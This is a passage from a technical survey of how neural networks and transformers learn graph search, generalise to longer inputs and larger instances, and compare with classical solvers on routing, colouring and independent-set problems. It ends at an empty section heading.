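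Other choices in the original experiment also made learning harder. Moving the target along the arm worked on small stars when every training example was new. It worked in only 3 of 20 runs when, as in the original experiment, the training set was fixed, there were more node names, and the question came after the graph.

One failure suggests that planning was not the main difficulty. Frydenlund trained models to list the first and last node of every arm before answering. They learned to find these nodes and sort one of the two groups, but usually could not match a first node to the last node of the same arm. Matching them requires following an arm from end to end, but not choosing between arms. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the whole task.

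These results refute the claim that next-token prediction cannot learn the task, but every change stopped working as the stars' arms became longer or more numerous. Frydenlund acknowledges that the results do not explain why models need shorter examples.

The dispute also helps explain why Saparov and colleagues had more success with stars. Their generator varied the number and length of the arms, so it included both short and long searches. Their network also let every token draw on every other token. In the language models that Frydenlund tested, each token could draw only on earlier tokens, and placing each arm's edges in order made the task easier.

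### Matching the examples to the network

Most of these findings fit the rule that training graphs should require searches of every length up to the longest the network can perform, but no longer. The naive generator rarely required more than two steps, so the network did not learn long searches. The unfiltered random graphs included connections too long for two layers, which rewarded degree counting. The path-star task gave the network no shorter searches to build on.

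To apply the rule, a researcher can measure how accuracy changes with the distance between nodes, as Ye and colleagues did, then generate graphs with an even spread of distances up to the distance at which accuracy falls. The generator must also remove cues such as node degree. The balanced generator does this by choosing the lookahead first and adding edges that make the start node harder to identify.

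The rule does not explain every result. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, deeper networks still failed on the two chains. Under the rule, adding layers should have removed the reward for degree counting, because a three-layer network can handle a diameter of 27 and no 20-node graph has a diameter above 19. The deeper networks probably failed because few of the training graphs came close to the networks' limit. But the networks that Saparov and colleagues trained on balanced graphs learned to search with lookaheads of at most 20, well below the 64 that six layers allow. How close the examples must come to the limit may therefore depend on the task and the generator.

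## Solving larger instances than those in training

The computation needed to find exact labels for NP-hard problems rises steeply with instance size, so a network that learned from small instances and could then solve large ones would be very useful.

The networks described so far rarely solved instances larger than those they trained on. For example, Saparov and colleagues trained search networks on lookaheads of up to 12, and these networks failed on lookaheads beyond 14.

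### Why larger instances are harder

A larger instance may contain node names and input positions that never appeared in training, so the network hasn't learned vectors for them. It may also need more rounds of computation than the network has layers. If the network writes its answer one step at a time, a longer answer also gives it more chances to make a mistake.

The statistics of the instances also change with size. In the ER(20, 0.08) graphs of Ye and colleagues, each node has about 1.5 neighbours on average. With 200 nodes and the same edge probability, almost every graph is connected and the average is about 16, so a rule based on node degree would need a different threshold. Attention changes as well, because its weights sum to one. In an input ten times as long, a relevant token shares that total with ten times as many others.

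### Shortest paths on new maps and over longer distances

*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests generalization to new graphs separately from generalization to longer paths. The training map was a 50 × 40 grid with some edges missing. Three test maps, with 900, 1,600 and 2,500 nodes, shared no nodes with it.

The model was an eight-layer transformer that never received a map as input. It learned all four maps from ten million random walks in a first stage of training. After this stage, its paths always followed existing edges but were never the shortest.

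In the second stage, the model learned to write a shortest path from a given start node to a given goal node as a series of compass directions. These paths were all on the training map and had at most 20 steps.

The model transferred well to the other maps. With a small training set, it found a shortest path for 94% of new pairs of nodes up to 20 steps apart when every training example used a different pair, and for 82% when the examples included 32 solutions per pair.

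Success depended most on the share of the map's nodes that appeared in the second stage. When 4% appeared, increasing the number of destinations per start node from one to the highest value tested raised success only from 8% to 29%. When 32% appeared, the same increase raised success from 47% to 91%.

The results were different for longer paths. The researchers split each path into two parts of at most 20 steps and also gave the model each part as a separate problem. The table shows the percentage solved.

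| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full path | 77.4 | 53.0 |
| One part, on average | 92.0 | 89.3 |
| Both parts | 84.6 | 79.6 |
| Full path, when the model solved both parts | 81.1 | 58.9 |

On paths of 31 to 40 steps, the model solved the full path much less often than it solved both parts, so its occasional mistakes on short paths were not the only problem. Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability, meaning that the model can solve the parts separately but cannot reliably apply what it has learned over a longer sequence.

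The term names the failure but not its cause. Unfamiliar positions are probably not the whole explanation, because the random walks in the first stage were much longer than 20 steps. The goal may also have been too far away. For distances of 1 to 20, the researchers could read the approximate remaining distance from the model's internal state with up to 86% accuracy. The model may use this estimate to choose its moves, and the estimate may be unreliable when the goal is 35 steps away. Splitting the path removes that difficulty because each part has a nearby goal.

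Adding paths of 32 or 34 steps, at about 1% of the training data, raised success on 30-step paths to nearly 90%. Adding paths of 22 or 24 steps had little effect even at 12% of the data, and adding 80-step paths made the results worse. This remedy requires labels for instances at least as large as the target, and size generalisation is meant to make those labels unnecessary.

In the same study, reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes several paths and is rewarded for each one that is a shortest path, never did better than the best supervised training, either on new maps or on longer paths. It did prevent the overfitting that occurred when supervised training went on too long. But it used the same short training problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewards on longer paths would have helped.

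Generating ten paths and keeping the shortest improved success, but accuracy still fell as paths got longer. On long paths, the reinforcement-learning model needed ten attempts to match the supervised model's single attempt.

### Which tasks should generalise

In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that a short program can solve in RASP-L, a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Huang and colleagues later made the conjecture precise using a related language, C-RASP, whose programs count how often conditions have held so far and compare the counts.

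For example, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets are balanced. At each position, it counts the opening and closing brackets so far and records a violation if there are more closing than opening brackets. It accepts the string if there are no violations and the final counts are equal. The same program works for strings of any length.

No C-RASP program can decide whether a string contains an even number of a's, a task called parity. Transformers trained on short strings usually fail at parity on longer ones, as the conjecture predicts.

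Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner succeeds on every task with a C-RASP program. The learner chooses the simplest transformer that gives the right answer on all inputs up to some length. Once that length is large enough, the chosen transformer also works on longer inputs, but the proof does not establish how long the training inputs must be.

### How long training inputs must be

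Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, studied this question. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with a two-state automaton, a machine that reads a string one letter at a time and moves between two states. It accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. Suppose that the correct answers are:

| String | empty | a | b | aa | ab | ba | bb |
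|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |

The empty string is accepted, so the starting state accepts. Since b is rejected, the other state must reject, and b must lead there. Since a is accepted, it must leave the machine in the starting state. From the other state, a changes nothing (ba is rejected) and b leads back to the start (bb is accepted). This determines the whole automaton, so strings of up to two letters are enough to learn how to classify strings of any length.

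This automaton checks whether the number of b's is even. A learner that considers only two-state automata therefore needs only very short examples to learn parity, a task on which transformers usually fail. The example length required depends on the rules the learner considers as well as on the task.

For C-RASP programs, Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size of the program, even for programs with only two levels of counting. They showed how to turn any polynomial equation into a program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a whole-number solution. The counts of certain letters in the string give the solution.

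The smallest solution of x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴ in positive whole numbers is x = 95,800, y = 217,519, z = 414,560 and w = 422,481. A program that accepts only strings whose letter counts solve this equation therefore rejects every string of fewer than a million letters. A learner trained only on such strings cannot distinguish it from a program that rejects everything. No algorithm can compute, for every polynomial equation, a string length that is sufficient to distinguish the two programs, because checking all strings up to that length would then decide whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for all polynomial equations.

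This result applies to transformers that do not round numbers inside attention. For transformers with fixed precision throughout, the researchers proved that a sufficient training length exists and is at most exponential in a polynomial of the network's precision, width and depth. Some tasks require exponential length. For example, a transformer with 16-bit precision can check whether a string contains at least 65,536 a's, but the answer is "no" for every string shorter than 65,536 characters.

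Yang and colleagues suggest that such requirements help explain why transformers fail on long inputs in practice. But their bounds concern the worst case, and most experiments use tasks with simple solutions. When a network fails at twice its training length, it is more likely because it encountered positions it hadn't seen in training or because it learned a shortcut.

### Program size and the choice of examples

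A restricted version of parity seemed to contradict the conjecture. If a string may contain at most 2k a's, a C-RASP program can check whether their number is even, yet transformers fail to generalise even for moderate k, such as 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, attribute this to the size of the program, which grows with k because it has to list every allowed count (0, 2, 4 and so on). A program that checks whether there are more than k a's only has to contain the number k, which takes about log k digits.

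Zetzsche and colleagues proved that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in the program's size. For the counting task, this upper bound is only polynomial in k, and in their experiments transformers generalised almost perfectly. For restricted parity, the bound is exponential in k. This is consistent with the failures on that task but does not prove them unavoidable, because fewer examples might be enough.

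Using longer training examples can also reduce how many are needed. One task in Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, is to decide whether all 15 letters of an alphabet appear in a string. About three in a million random 15-letter strings contain all of them, compared with over 98% of random 100-letter strings. A training set of short strings would therefore contain almost no positive examples.

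Henry and colleagues proved that when training strings are near the minimum useful length, making them modestly longer can exponentially reduce the number of examples needed. In their experiments, they tested transformers on strings five times as long as those in training. Training on a few long strings often worked better than training on many short ones with the same total number of tokens, but beyond a certain length, adding more examples helped more than making them longer.

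This trade-off may be less favourable for NP-hard problems, because the analysis counts tokens and not the time needed to compute labels. At the speeds Gal and colleagues measured, a solver could produce 58 pairs of formulas with 100 variables in the time needed for one pair with 200.

### Checking long plans

*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the same theory to predict when a transformer can learn to check plans. The transformer receives an initial state, a list of actions and a goal, and has to decide whether each action is possible when its turn comes and whether the plan reaches the goal.

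The difficulty depends on when each action is allowed. Suppose one action adds red balls to a bag and another removes all of them. If adding is allowed only when the bag has no red balls, and removing only when it has some, a network can determine whether the bag has red balls by counting additions and removals. If redundant actions are allowed, counting no longer works. After "add, add, remove", there is one more addition than removal, but the bag has no red balls. The network has to find the last relevant action instead, and no C-RASP program can do this for plans of every length.

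Sarrof and colleagues proved that C-RASP programs can check plans if every effect of an action changes the state, or if actions never undo anything. They also extended C-RASP to cover plans with more objects than in training.

They then trained transformers on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Accuracy remained high on the kinds of plan where they had predicted success. When the ball problem allowed redundant actions, accuracy fell as plans got longer.

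The clearest contrast came from Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. Accuracy was no better than guessing with one action per light, but perfect with a separate action for each combination of states that the light and its neighbours could be in (eight for a corner light). The separate actions give the network extra information by specifying the states of the affected lights, so it no longer has to work them out from whether the number of presses is odd or even.

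Checking a plan is usually much easier than finding one, so these results do not show that a transformer could learn to plan over longer sequences.

### Changing how positions work

Sarrof and colleagues describe one remedy for untrained positions, which is to start each training input at a random position. If training inputs have 100 tokens and start anywhere from position 1 to 101, training updates all the position vectors needed for inputs of 200 tokens. Random starts also make the network less likely to rely on absolute positions.

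Position coupling, which Cho and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives related tokens the same position number. In an addition problem, the units digits of both numbers and of the answer share one position, the tens digits share another, and so on. With this scheme, small transformers trained on numbers of up to 30 digits could add 200-digit numbers. But the researchers had to know which digits belong together, so they supplied part of the addition method. In graph problems, it is often unclear which tokens should share a position.

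### More iterations for deeper problems

*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses a looped network to evaluate nested expressions such as ((2 + 3) * 4). The network can run more iterations on more deeply nested expressions. Each iteration evaluates the innermost brackets and replaces them with their values, and the network stops when no brackets remain.

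The researchers tested networks on three tasks: arithmetic modulo 10, true-or-false formulas, and ListOps, which combines operations such as maximum and median on short lists of digits. The networks had 924, 280 and 4,416 parameters respectively. The networks trained only on expressions with one or two levels of nesting, with the final value as the label. Of 30 training runs, 28 succeeded, and the networks from those runs correctly answered every test problem. The test problems had 3 to 30 levels of nesting and up to 41,389 tokens.

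Ordinary looped transformers did much worse with the same training examples, even though the researchers gave them the number of iterations to run, so extra iterations were not enough on their own. In the version with learned positions, accuracy on true-or-false formulas fell from 100% at two levels to 55% at three, where guessing would give 50%. On ListOps, it fell from 98% to 37%. Two other ways of encoding positions gave similar results.

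The successful network had most of the method built in. Its position encoding adds up bracket counts to find the deepest expressions, a mask prevents attention from crossing their boundaries, and a gate leaves the rest of the input unchanged. The network still had to learn which symbols open and close brackets, how to move information within an expression, and the result of each basic operation. For arithmetic, there are only 200 combinations of two digits and an operator. Once the network has learned these and moves information correctly, the design ensures that it works at any depth.

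The method also requires every expression to be fully bracketed. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly handle long addition, where a carry can pass through many digits. Graph problems usually have no brackets to show which part to solve next.

### Classical algorithms as training data

The CLRS benchmark, which Veličković and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether networks can learn 30 algorithms from a standard textbook, including sorting, string matching and several methods for searching graphs. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) describes the large gap between training and test sizes as a key feature of the benchmark's design. The original training instances have 16 nodes and the test instances have 64.

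The benchmark represents each problem as a graph and records the algorithm's state after every step. For a breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node, the record shows which nodes the search has reached so far. A graph neural network learns from these intermediate states, called hints, to imitate each step as well as produce the final answer. At test time, the network normally has to generate the hints itself, so an early mistake can affect later steps.

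In 2022, Ibarz and colleagues raised the average test score to about three quarters with an improved graph neural network. They also trained a single network to carry out many of the algorithms. Scores differ greatly between algorithms. According to *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025), existing networks consistently solved breadth-first search at 64 nodes, but results for depth-first search varied widely. One method reached 100% per-node accuracy on depth-first search by adding hints that the benchmark does not normally provide.

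Measured accuracy also depends on whether a test scores individual nodes or whole graphs. On two other tasks, finding shortest paths with the Bellman–Ford algorithm and minimum spanning trees with Prim's algorithm, existing networks were right about most nodes but got few graphs completely right.

The best results come from Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning, which Rodionov and Prokhorenkova published in 2025. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) reports that this method achieved perfect scores on several graph algorithms, on instances larger than those in training. The network restricts each node to a limited number of distinct states, so small numerical errors do not build up from step to step. Separate operations handle continuous values such as edge lengths.

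This method also relies on built-in structure. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* notes that the method's operations closely mirror those of the classical algorithms, and that training gives the network the correct previous state at every step. Researchers therefore need to know an algorithm before they can train a network to carry it out.

Some newer networks depend less on following each recorded step. *FloydNet* (2026) trains a separate model for each of the 30 tasks. It tests them on problems of up to size 256 without giving them the correct intermediate states. Each layer combines information about pairs of nodes through a third node. This resembles the Floyd–Warshall algorithm for shortest paths, so the design still favours certain kinds of solution.

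The textbook algorithms behind the CLRS tasks are fast enough to label even large instances. For an NP-hard problem, a researcher can record the steps of an exact solver on small instances, but the number of steps may grow exponentially with instance size. An approximate algorithm avoids this, but its steps do not always lead to the best answer. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* reports that the discrete method, despite its perfect scores on classical algorithms, did not generalise well to optimisation problems that require such approximations.

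## Optimisation problems trained on solution quality, and how they compare with classical solvers

A network that learns to imitate a solver needs the solver's answers, which take a lot of computation to produce for large NP-hard instances. Networks can learn optimisation problems without these answers, because a program can score a proposed solution almost instantly, even when finding the best one would take days. The network proposes solutions, the program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Researchers can therefore train on instances as large as the ones they want to solve. They disagree about whether the resulting networks outperform classical solvers, which specialists have refined for decades.

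### Learning from the length of a tour

A routing network often builds a tour one city at a time. At each step it gives every unvisited city a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next city. The probability p(τ) of a whole tour τ is the product of the probabilities of these choices. Training should reduce the average length of the tours that the network draws. The policy-gradient formula shows how this average changes with the network's parameters:

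∇E[L(τ)] = E[(L(τ) − b) ∇log p(τ)]

Here L(τ) is the length of the tour, E is the average over tours drawn by the network, ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameters, and b is a baseline, a typical length used for comparison. The program estimates the right-hand side by averaging over a few drawn tours, then shifts the parameters in the opposite direction. This makes tours shorter than b more likely and longer ones less likely.

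Suppose there are five cities, with city 1 at (0, 0), city 2 at (4, 0), city 3 at (8, 0), city 4 at (4, 3) and city 5 at (0, 3). The network starts at city 1 and draws two tours:

- 1–2–3–4–5–1, with length 4 + 4 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 20
- 1–4–3–2–5–1, with length 5 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 3 = 22

Their mean is the baseline, b = 21, so L − b is −1 for the shorter tour and +1 for the longer one. An untrained network might give each of the four possible first moves a probability of 25%. If the scores are the parameters and the step size is 1, the update raises the score for city 2 by 0.5 and lowers the score for city 4 by 0.5. The probability of going first to city 2 rises to 39%, and the probability for city 4 falls to 14%.

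Without a baseline, the same two tours would lower both cities' scores, by 4.75 and 5.75, and raise the scores for cities 3 and 5, which the network had not sampled. These errors cancel out over many samples, so the formula holds for any fixed b, but a good baseline makes training much less noisy.

This calculation does not use the shortest tour, so the gaps that Yehuda and colleagues proved for labelled samplers do not restrict training. Measuring how much longer a tour is than the shortest one still requires a solver.

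### Penalties for broken constraints

Another method avoids sampling by turning the problem into a formula that training can minimise directly. An independent set is a set of nodes with no edge between any two of them, and finding the largest one is NP-hard. The network gives each node i a number pᵢ between 0 and 1, and training minimises

−A Σ pᵢ + B Σ pᵢpⱼ,

where the first sum covers all nodes and the second covers all edges i–j. The first term rewards large sets, and the second penalises choosing both ends of an edge. If B is greater than A, the best choice of zeros and ones is always a valid independent set, because removing one end of a broken edge costs A and saves at least B.

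In the six-node graph with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–5 and 4–6, with A = 1 and B = 2, the set {1, 3, 4} scores −3. Adding node 5 would put both ends of edge 3–5 in the set and raise the score to −2, which is worse. If every pᵢ starts at 0.5, the derivative is 1 for nodes 2 and 3 and zero for the rest, so training first lowers p₂ and p₃. This removes the penalty on nodes 1 and 5, so p₁ and p₅ then rise towards 1.

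A message-passing network whose nodes all start with the same vector cannot distinguish node 4 from node 6, so both stay at a probability of 0.5. A simple decoder breaks the tie by going through the nodes from most to least probable and adding each one to the set unless it neighbours a node already there. The result is {1, 4, 5} or {1, 5, 6}, both as large as possible.

*Can Computational Reducibility Lead to Transferable Models for Graph Combinatorial Optimization?* (Cantürk, Sabourin and colleagues, 2026) lists similar formulas for five other problems, including graph colouring. Formulas with the same best solution can lead to very different training results. On a set of graphs whose largest cliques average 19.07 nodes, the paper's network found cliques averaging 16.92 nodes, while a nearly identical network trained with another valid formula had found cliques averaging 15.87.

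### Routes on larger maps

In 2019, Wouter Kool, Herke van Hoof and Max Welling trained an attention model with the policy gradient on random maps of up to 100 cities, placed uniformly in a square. Their baseline was the length of the tour that an earlier version of the network built by always choosing the most probable next city. Many later routing solvers used these maps. In 2022, Chaitanya Joshi and colleagues showed that solvers trained on small maps became less accurate on larger ones. Training from scratch on large maps required very many samples, and training on small maps first and then continuing on large ones worked better.

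*Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in ResizeCO, released in October 2026. The network first trains on small maps with known solutions, learning to predict a random share of the edges hidden from each route. It outputs a table with a probability for every pair of cities.

The network then trains on unlabelled maps of the target size, using only route length:

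1. From a random starting city, draw each next city according to the table, excluding cities already visited. Repeat this from other starting cities to get a group of routes.
2. Improve each route with 2-opt, which replaces two edges with a shorter pair.
3. Subtract the group's mean length from each route's length, and divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Update the network with the policy gradient, adding a penalty for moving too far from the version trained on small maps.

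In the five-city example, 2-opt would replace the crossing edges 1–4 and 2–5 with 1–2 and 4–5, turning the longer tour into the shorter one, so training would treat both tours as equally good. This makes sense because ResizeCO also runs a local search on its routes after training, so easily repaired mistakes do little harm.

Davidovitch and colleagues tested ResizeCO on the travelling salesman problem and on vehicle routing, in which vehicles with limited capacity make several round trips from a depot. The table compares ResizeCO with MaskCO, the diffusion solver it builds on, and with fast settings of two leading classical programs, LKH-3 for the travelling salesman problem and HGS for vehicle routing. Each entry shows how much longer the solutions were, on average, than a near-optimal reference solution, and the time taken to solve the whole test set.

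| Problem and sizes (training → test) | ResizeCO | MaskCO | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tours, 100 → 500 | 0.33%, 2.6 s | 3.99%, 1 s | 0.12%, 8.6 s |
| Tours, 500 → 1,000 | 0.21%, 5.9 s | 0.66%, 23 s | 0.14%, 23 s |
| Tours, 1,000 → 10,000 | 2.05%, 34 s | 5.26%, 3.4 min | 0.09%, 5.6 min |
| Vehicles, 100 → 500 | 3.18%, 14 s | 5.90%, 11 s | 2.96%, 52 s |
| Vehicles, 500 → 1,000 | 2.76%, 13 s | 3.98%, 11 s | 2.44%, 2.4 min |
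| Vehicles, 1,000 → 10,000 | −0.10%, 50 min | 7.97%, 1 h | 0.85%, 2.2 h |

In the first five rows, the classical program found shorter routes but took three to eleven times as long. In the last row, ResizeCO was faster and found shorter routes. Its routes were even slightly shorter than the reference solutions, which HGS took 512 hours to find, so those references were not optimal.

Both stages of training were necessary. On tours of 500 cities, the excess rose from 0.33% to 2.71% without the training on route length, and to 2.29% without the initial training on small labelled maps. Replacing the new local search with 2-opt raised it only to 0.46%.

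The results were weaker on real maps than on random ones. On vehicle-routing benchmarks with 7,000 to 15,000 nodes, ResizeCO's routes were 8.64% longer than the reference solutions, and MaskCO's were 18.37% longer. Better reference solutions may explain part of the difference from random maps, but the real maps also have a different geometry from the training maps.

### Graph colouring with planted answers

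Labels for some optimisation problems take little compute to produce. For example, a generator can make a k-colourable graph by assigning one of k colours to each node and then adding edges only between nodes of different colours. This method never produces graphs that need more than k colours, but a network that only has to find colourings doesn't need them.

*SCONE* (Pellizzoni and Weber, 2026) used planted colourings to train a graph neural network that colours one node at a time. After each choice, the network recalculates its scores for the remaining nodes, so it can give different colours to neighbouring nodes that looked identical at the start.

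The names of the colours are arbitrary, so SCONE stores a separate vector for every colour at every node. It processes these vectors with the same parameters, so exchanging red and blue in the input exchanges them in the output. Trained on only 100 Sudoku puzzles, SCONE solved 49% of the test puzzles, compared with 2% for a version without this symmetry. The design also lets the same network work with any number of colours.

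Pellizzoni and Weber trained one network only on synthetic graphs and tested it on real exam timetables, where nodes are exams, edges join exams with students in common, and colours are time slots. They also used queen graphs, where edges join chessboard squares that a queen can move between. The table shows the percentage of graphs solved and the average time per graph.

| Method | 4 smaller timetables | 5 larger timetables | 3 queen graphs |
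|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE | 100%, 0.8 s | 100%, 4.9 s | 100%, 0.5 s |
| ANYCSP (learned) | 100%, 0.9 s | 70%, 26 s | 97%, 4 s |
| ACE (classical) | 100%, 0.7 s | 100%, 66 s | 67%, 207 s |
| Integer programming | 50%, 329 s | 20%, 549 s | 100%, 171 s |

These are strong results for a network that was never trained on timetables, although they cover only 12 graphs. A separate version of SCONE, trained on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles, solved all 4,000 test puzzles, while Jolicoeur-Martineau's TRM solved 94.9%. SCONE cannot prove that a graph has no colouring, and it may need one run of the network per node, which makes it slow on very large graphs.

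### Transfer from one problem to another

Complexity theorists often solve one problem by translating it into another. Cantürk and colleagues asked whether a network's training on one problem similarly transfers to another. They began with independent sets and vertex covers. A vertex cover is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge, so no edge joins two nodes outside it. Those outside nodes therefore form an independent set, and the smallest cover gives the largest one.

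A network trained on independent sets quickly learned to find vertex covers after the signs in its output layer were reversed. Within 15 further passes through the data, its covers averaged 211.56 nodes, about the same as the 211.69 of a network trained on covers from scratch for 300 passes. Retraining only the output layer gave an average of 212.39, so most of what the network had learned was useful without any change.

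A clique in a graph is an independent set in the complement graph, which has edges only between the nodes that the original leaves unconnected. Transferring from independent sets to cliques was harder, because the complement of a sparse graph is dense. A network that had learned to find independent sets found cliques of 15.52 nodes on average after only its output layer was retrained. Retraining the whole network raised the average to 16.82, close to the 16.92 reached by training from scratch, in less than a third of the training time.

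The study shows that transfer can reduce the training needed, but the solutions were not competitive. When trained from scratch on that problem, the network found independent sets averaging 18.12 nodes, while the commercial solver Gurobi averaged 19.98. In *Unrealized Expectations*, Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) measured 19.11 on the same kind of graphs for the best of 20 runs of a greedy rule that needs no training.

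### PatternBoost

Charton and colleagues used scores in another way in PatternBoost, their system for finding mathematical objects with extreme properties. The score determines which objects go into the training set, and the transformer learns to produce similar ones:

1. Run a simple local search from many starting points.
2. Keep the best quarter of the results.
3. Train a transformer to generate objects like these.
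4. Use its output as new starting points for the local search, and repeat.

One example of the loop is the search for a 20-node graph with as many edges as possible and no triangles. The known maximum is 100 edges, reached only by splitting the nodes into two groups of ten and joining every node in one group to every node in the other. The local search deletes edges until no triangles remain, then adds random edges, without creating triangles, until no more can be added. In 40,000 runs from an empty graph, the most common result was 66 edges. The best was 99, which only two runs reached.

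The researchers trained a tiny two-layer transformer of width 16 on the best quarter of these graphs. Starting from the 37,000 usable graphs the transformer generated, the local search reached 99 edges in 47 cases and 100 edges in 46. After five more rounds, the transformer produced almost only graphs with the two-group structure. Without the local search, the best triangle-free graph after 50 rounds had only 48 edges.

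PatternBoost also disproved a mathematical conjecture. A six-dimensional cube has 64 corners, and opposite corners are six steps apart along its edges. The problem is to delete as many edges as possible while keeping every pair of corners within six steps of each other. The conjecture implied that at least 82 edges must remain, but PatternBoost found a solution with 81, the first progress on the problem in 30 years.

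Another problem is to choose as many points as possible from a square grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. On a 64 × 64 grid, about three months of specialised searches had found 108 points. Adding the transformer raised this to 110 within a few days. On a 100 × 100 grid, it raised the best result from 154 to 160.

PatternBoost does not always outperform specialised search. For graphs without four-node cycles, it matched the known optimum at every size from 20 to 30 nodes, but at 40 nodes its best graph had only 117 edges out of a possible 127. In a problem about matrices of zeros and ones, two weeks of work on a handcrafted search produced a score of 5.20 million, compared with 5.10 million for PatternBoost.

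### Greedy algorithms against graph networks

In 2022, three researchers at Amazon published a graph neural network for independent sets and similar problems. They trained it from scratch on each graph, using a penalty like the one above. They reported that it matched or outperformed existing solvers and could handle problems with millions of variables. For independent sets, however, they compared it only with an algorithm whose running time grew nearly as fast as the cube of the number of nodes.

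Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, repeated the comparison with a much simpler greedy algorithm. At each step, it adds the node with the fewest remaining neighbours to the set, then deletes that node and its neighbours from the graph. On random graphs in which every node has five neighbours, it found independent sets 6% larger than the network's. On graphs with a million nodes, it was also more than 10,000 times faster, running on a laptop.

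They argued that even this test was too easy. On such sparse graphs, standard methods such as simulated annealing find independent sets within 1% of the largest size that physicists' calculations predict. They proposed testing on random graphs with more than 16 neighbours per node, where the large independent sets form separate clusters and a search can easily get stuck.

Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023), in *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, answered that sparse graphs favour greedy methods and do not represent the range of problems their network can handle. They also changed the network's layer type and raised the penalty for broken edges from 2 to 10. The network then matched the greedy algorithm on graphs with three neighbours per node, though a small gap remained on graphs with five. Later in 2023, in *Reply to: Inability of a graph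 neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms*, they told another critic that their networks could outperform greedy algorithms on dense graphs, citing their results on colouring.

These replies show that the network could do better than the original test suggested, but not that it was better than the greedy algorithm at independent sets. Schuetz and colleagues also pointed out that their network's running time grew as n^0.8, compared with n^1.15 for the greedy algorithm. This makes the network faster only on enormous graphs. If it were 100 times slower than the greedy algorithm at a million nodes, it would catch up at about 500 billion nodes.

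### Replacing the network with random numbers

A learned solver often combines a network with conventional search, and the search may account for most of the solver's performance. In *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*, Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022) examined an influential solver that Zhuwen Li, Qifeng Chen and Vladlen Koltun published in 2018. Its network estimates how likely each node is to belong to the largest independent set, and a tree search tries the most likely nodes first. The solver also uses two techniques from KaMIS, a classical program for this problem, to shrink the graph without losing the best solution and to improve solutions by local search.

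Böther and colleagues rewrote the solver and replaced the network's estimates with random numbers. On 500 graphs derived from hard 3-SAT formulas, the random version found sets of 426.48 nodes on average, and the trained network found sets of 426.25. The random version also had two small improvements to the search, but the researchers found no benefit from the network in other tests either. Without the techniques from KaMIS, the trained network solved only two of the 500 graphs within 30 seconds, even though it had trained on graphs of this kind. The researchers could not reproduce the published results and could not reach Li's group.

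The same test gave a different result for Learning What to Defer (LwD), a solver trained by reinforcement learning. Its solutions became noticeably worse when random numbers replaced its network. LwD was also fast, taking an average of four seconds on one standard set of graphs where KaMIS took 121. SCONE's network also improves its results. When Pellizzoni and Weber replaced the network's scores with a rule that picks the colour causing the fewest conflicts, SCONE solved fewer graphs on every benchmark, with especially large drops on Sudoku and the timetables.

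### Later comparisons

Wu and colleagues tested newer solvers on independent sets under conditions that favoured the learned ones. Each network trained for up to 96 hours on powerful graphics processors, usually on graphs of the same kind and size as the test graphs. KaMIS ran on one processor thread for at most 24 hours. The table gives the average size of the sets found by the greedy rule, KaMIS, LwD and DIFUSCO (a diffusion model trained on solved graphs). The last row uses graphs from a generator designed to produce hard instances.

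| Test graphs | Greedy | KaMIS | LwD | DIFUSCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nodes, 10 neighbours each | 303.3 | 316.1 | 311.3 | 303.9 |
| 1,000 nodes, 100 neighbours each | 60.6 | 66.6 | 63.9 | 55.4 |
| 3,000 nodes, 30 neighbours each | 451.9 | 493.1 | 473.3 | 413.4 |
| Hard graphs, 800–1,200 nodes | 39.2 | 43.0 | 32.6 | 36.2 |

KaMIS was ahead in every row, and its lead over the networks generally grew as graphs became larger or denser. This is evidence against the idea that dense graphs favour neural methods, although Wu and colleagues did not test Schuetz's network. On the hard graphs, none of the four learned solvers matched the greedy rule.

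One of these solvers, LTFT, had largely learned that rule. It builds a set one node at a time, and on most of the denser random graphs it chose a node with the fewest remaining neighbours in over 85% of steps. KaMIS and the other strong solvers often departed from the greedy choice early and followed it later. Unlike LTFT, KaMIS can also remove nodes it has already chosen.

Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, including Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, again found that classical algorithms outperformed graph neural networks, this time on new sets of hard random problems (*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, 2026). Later in 2026, the ResizeCO and SCONE results were more favourable to learned methods, but they concern routing under short time limits and graph colouring, so they don't contradict the findings on independent sets.

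### Conditions for a fair test

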